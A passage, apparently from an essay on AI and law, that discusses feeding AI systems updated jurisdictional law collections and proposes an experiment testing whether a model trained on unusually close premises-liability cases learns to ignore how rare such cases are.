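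Kolt and colleagues suggest giving AI systems regularly updated collections of each jurisdiction's law to consult when they answer. The systems could then take rules from opinions and frequencies from surveys or dockets, keeping the two separate. The collections would not fill the gaps between precedents, though.

The experiment with invented disputes could also test the labels. Researchers would train another model on the sample with too many close cases, this time labeling each text, and then ask it about ordinary falls without a label. If its answers still blamed the shopkeeper half the time, the model would have learned to recognize a published opinion but not to allow for how unusual such cases are.
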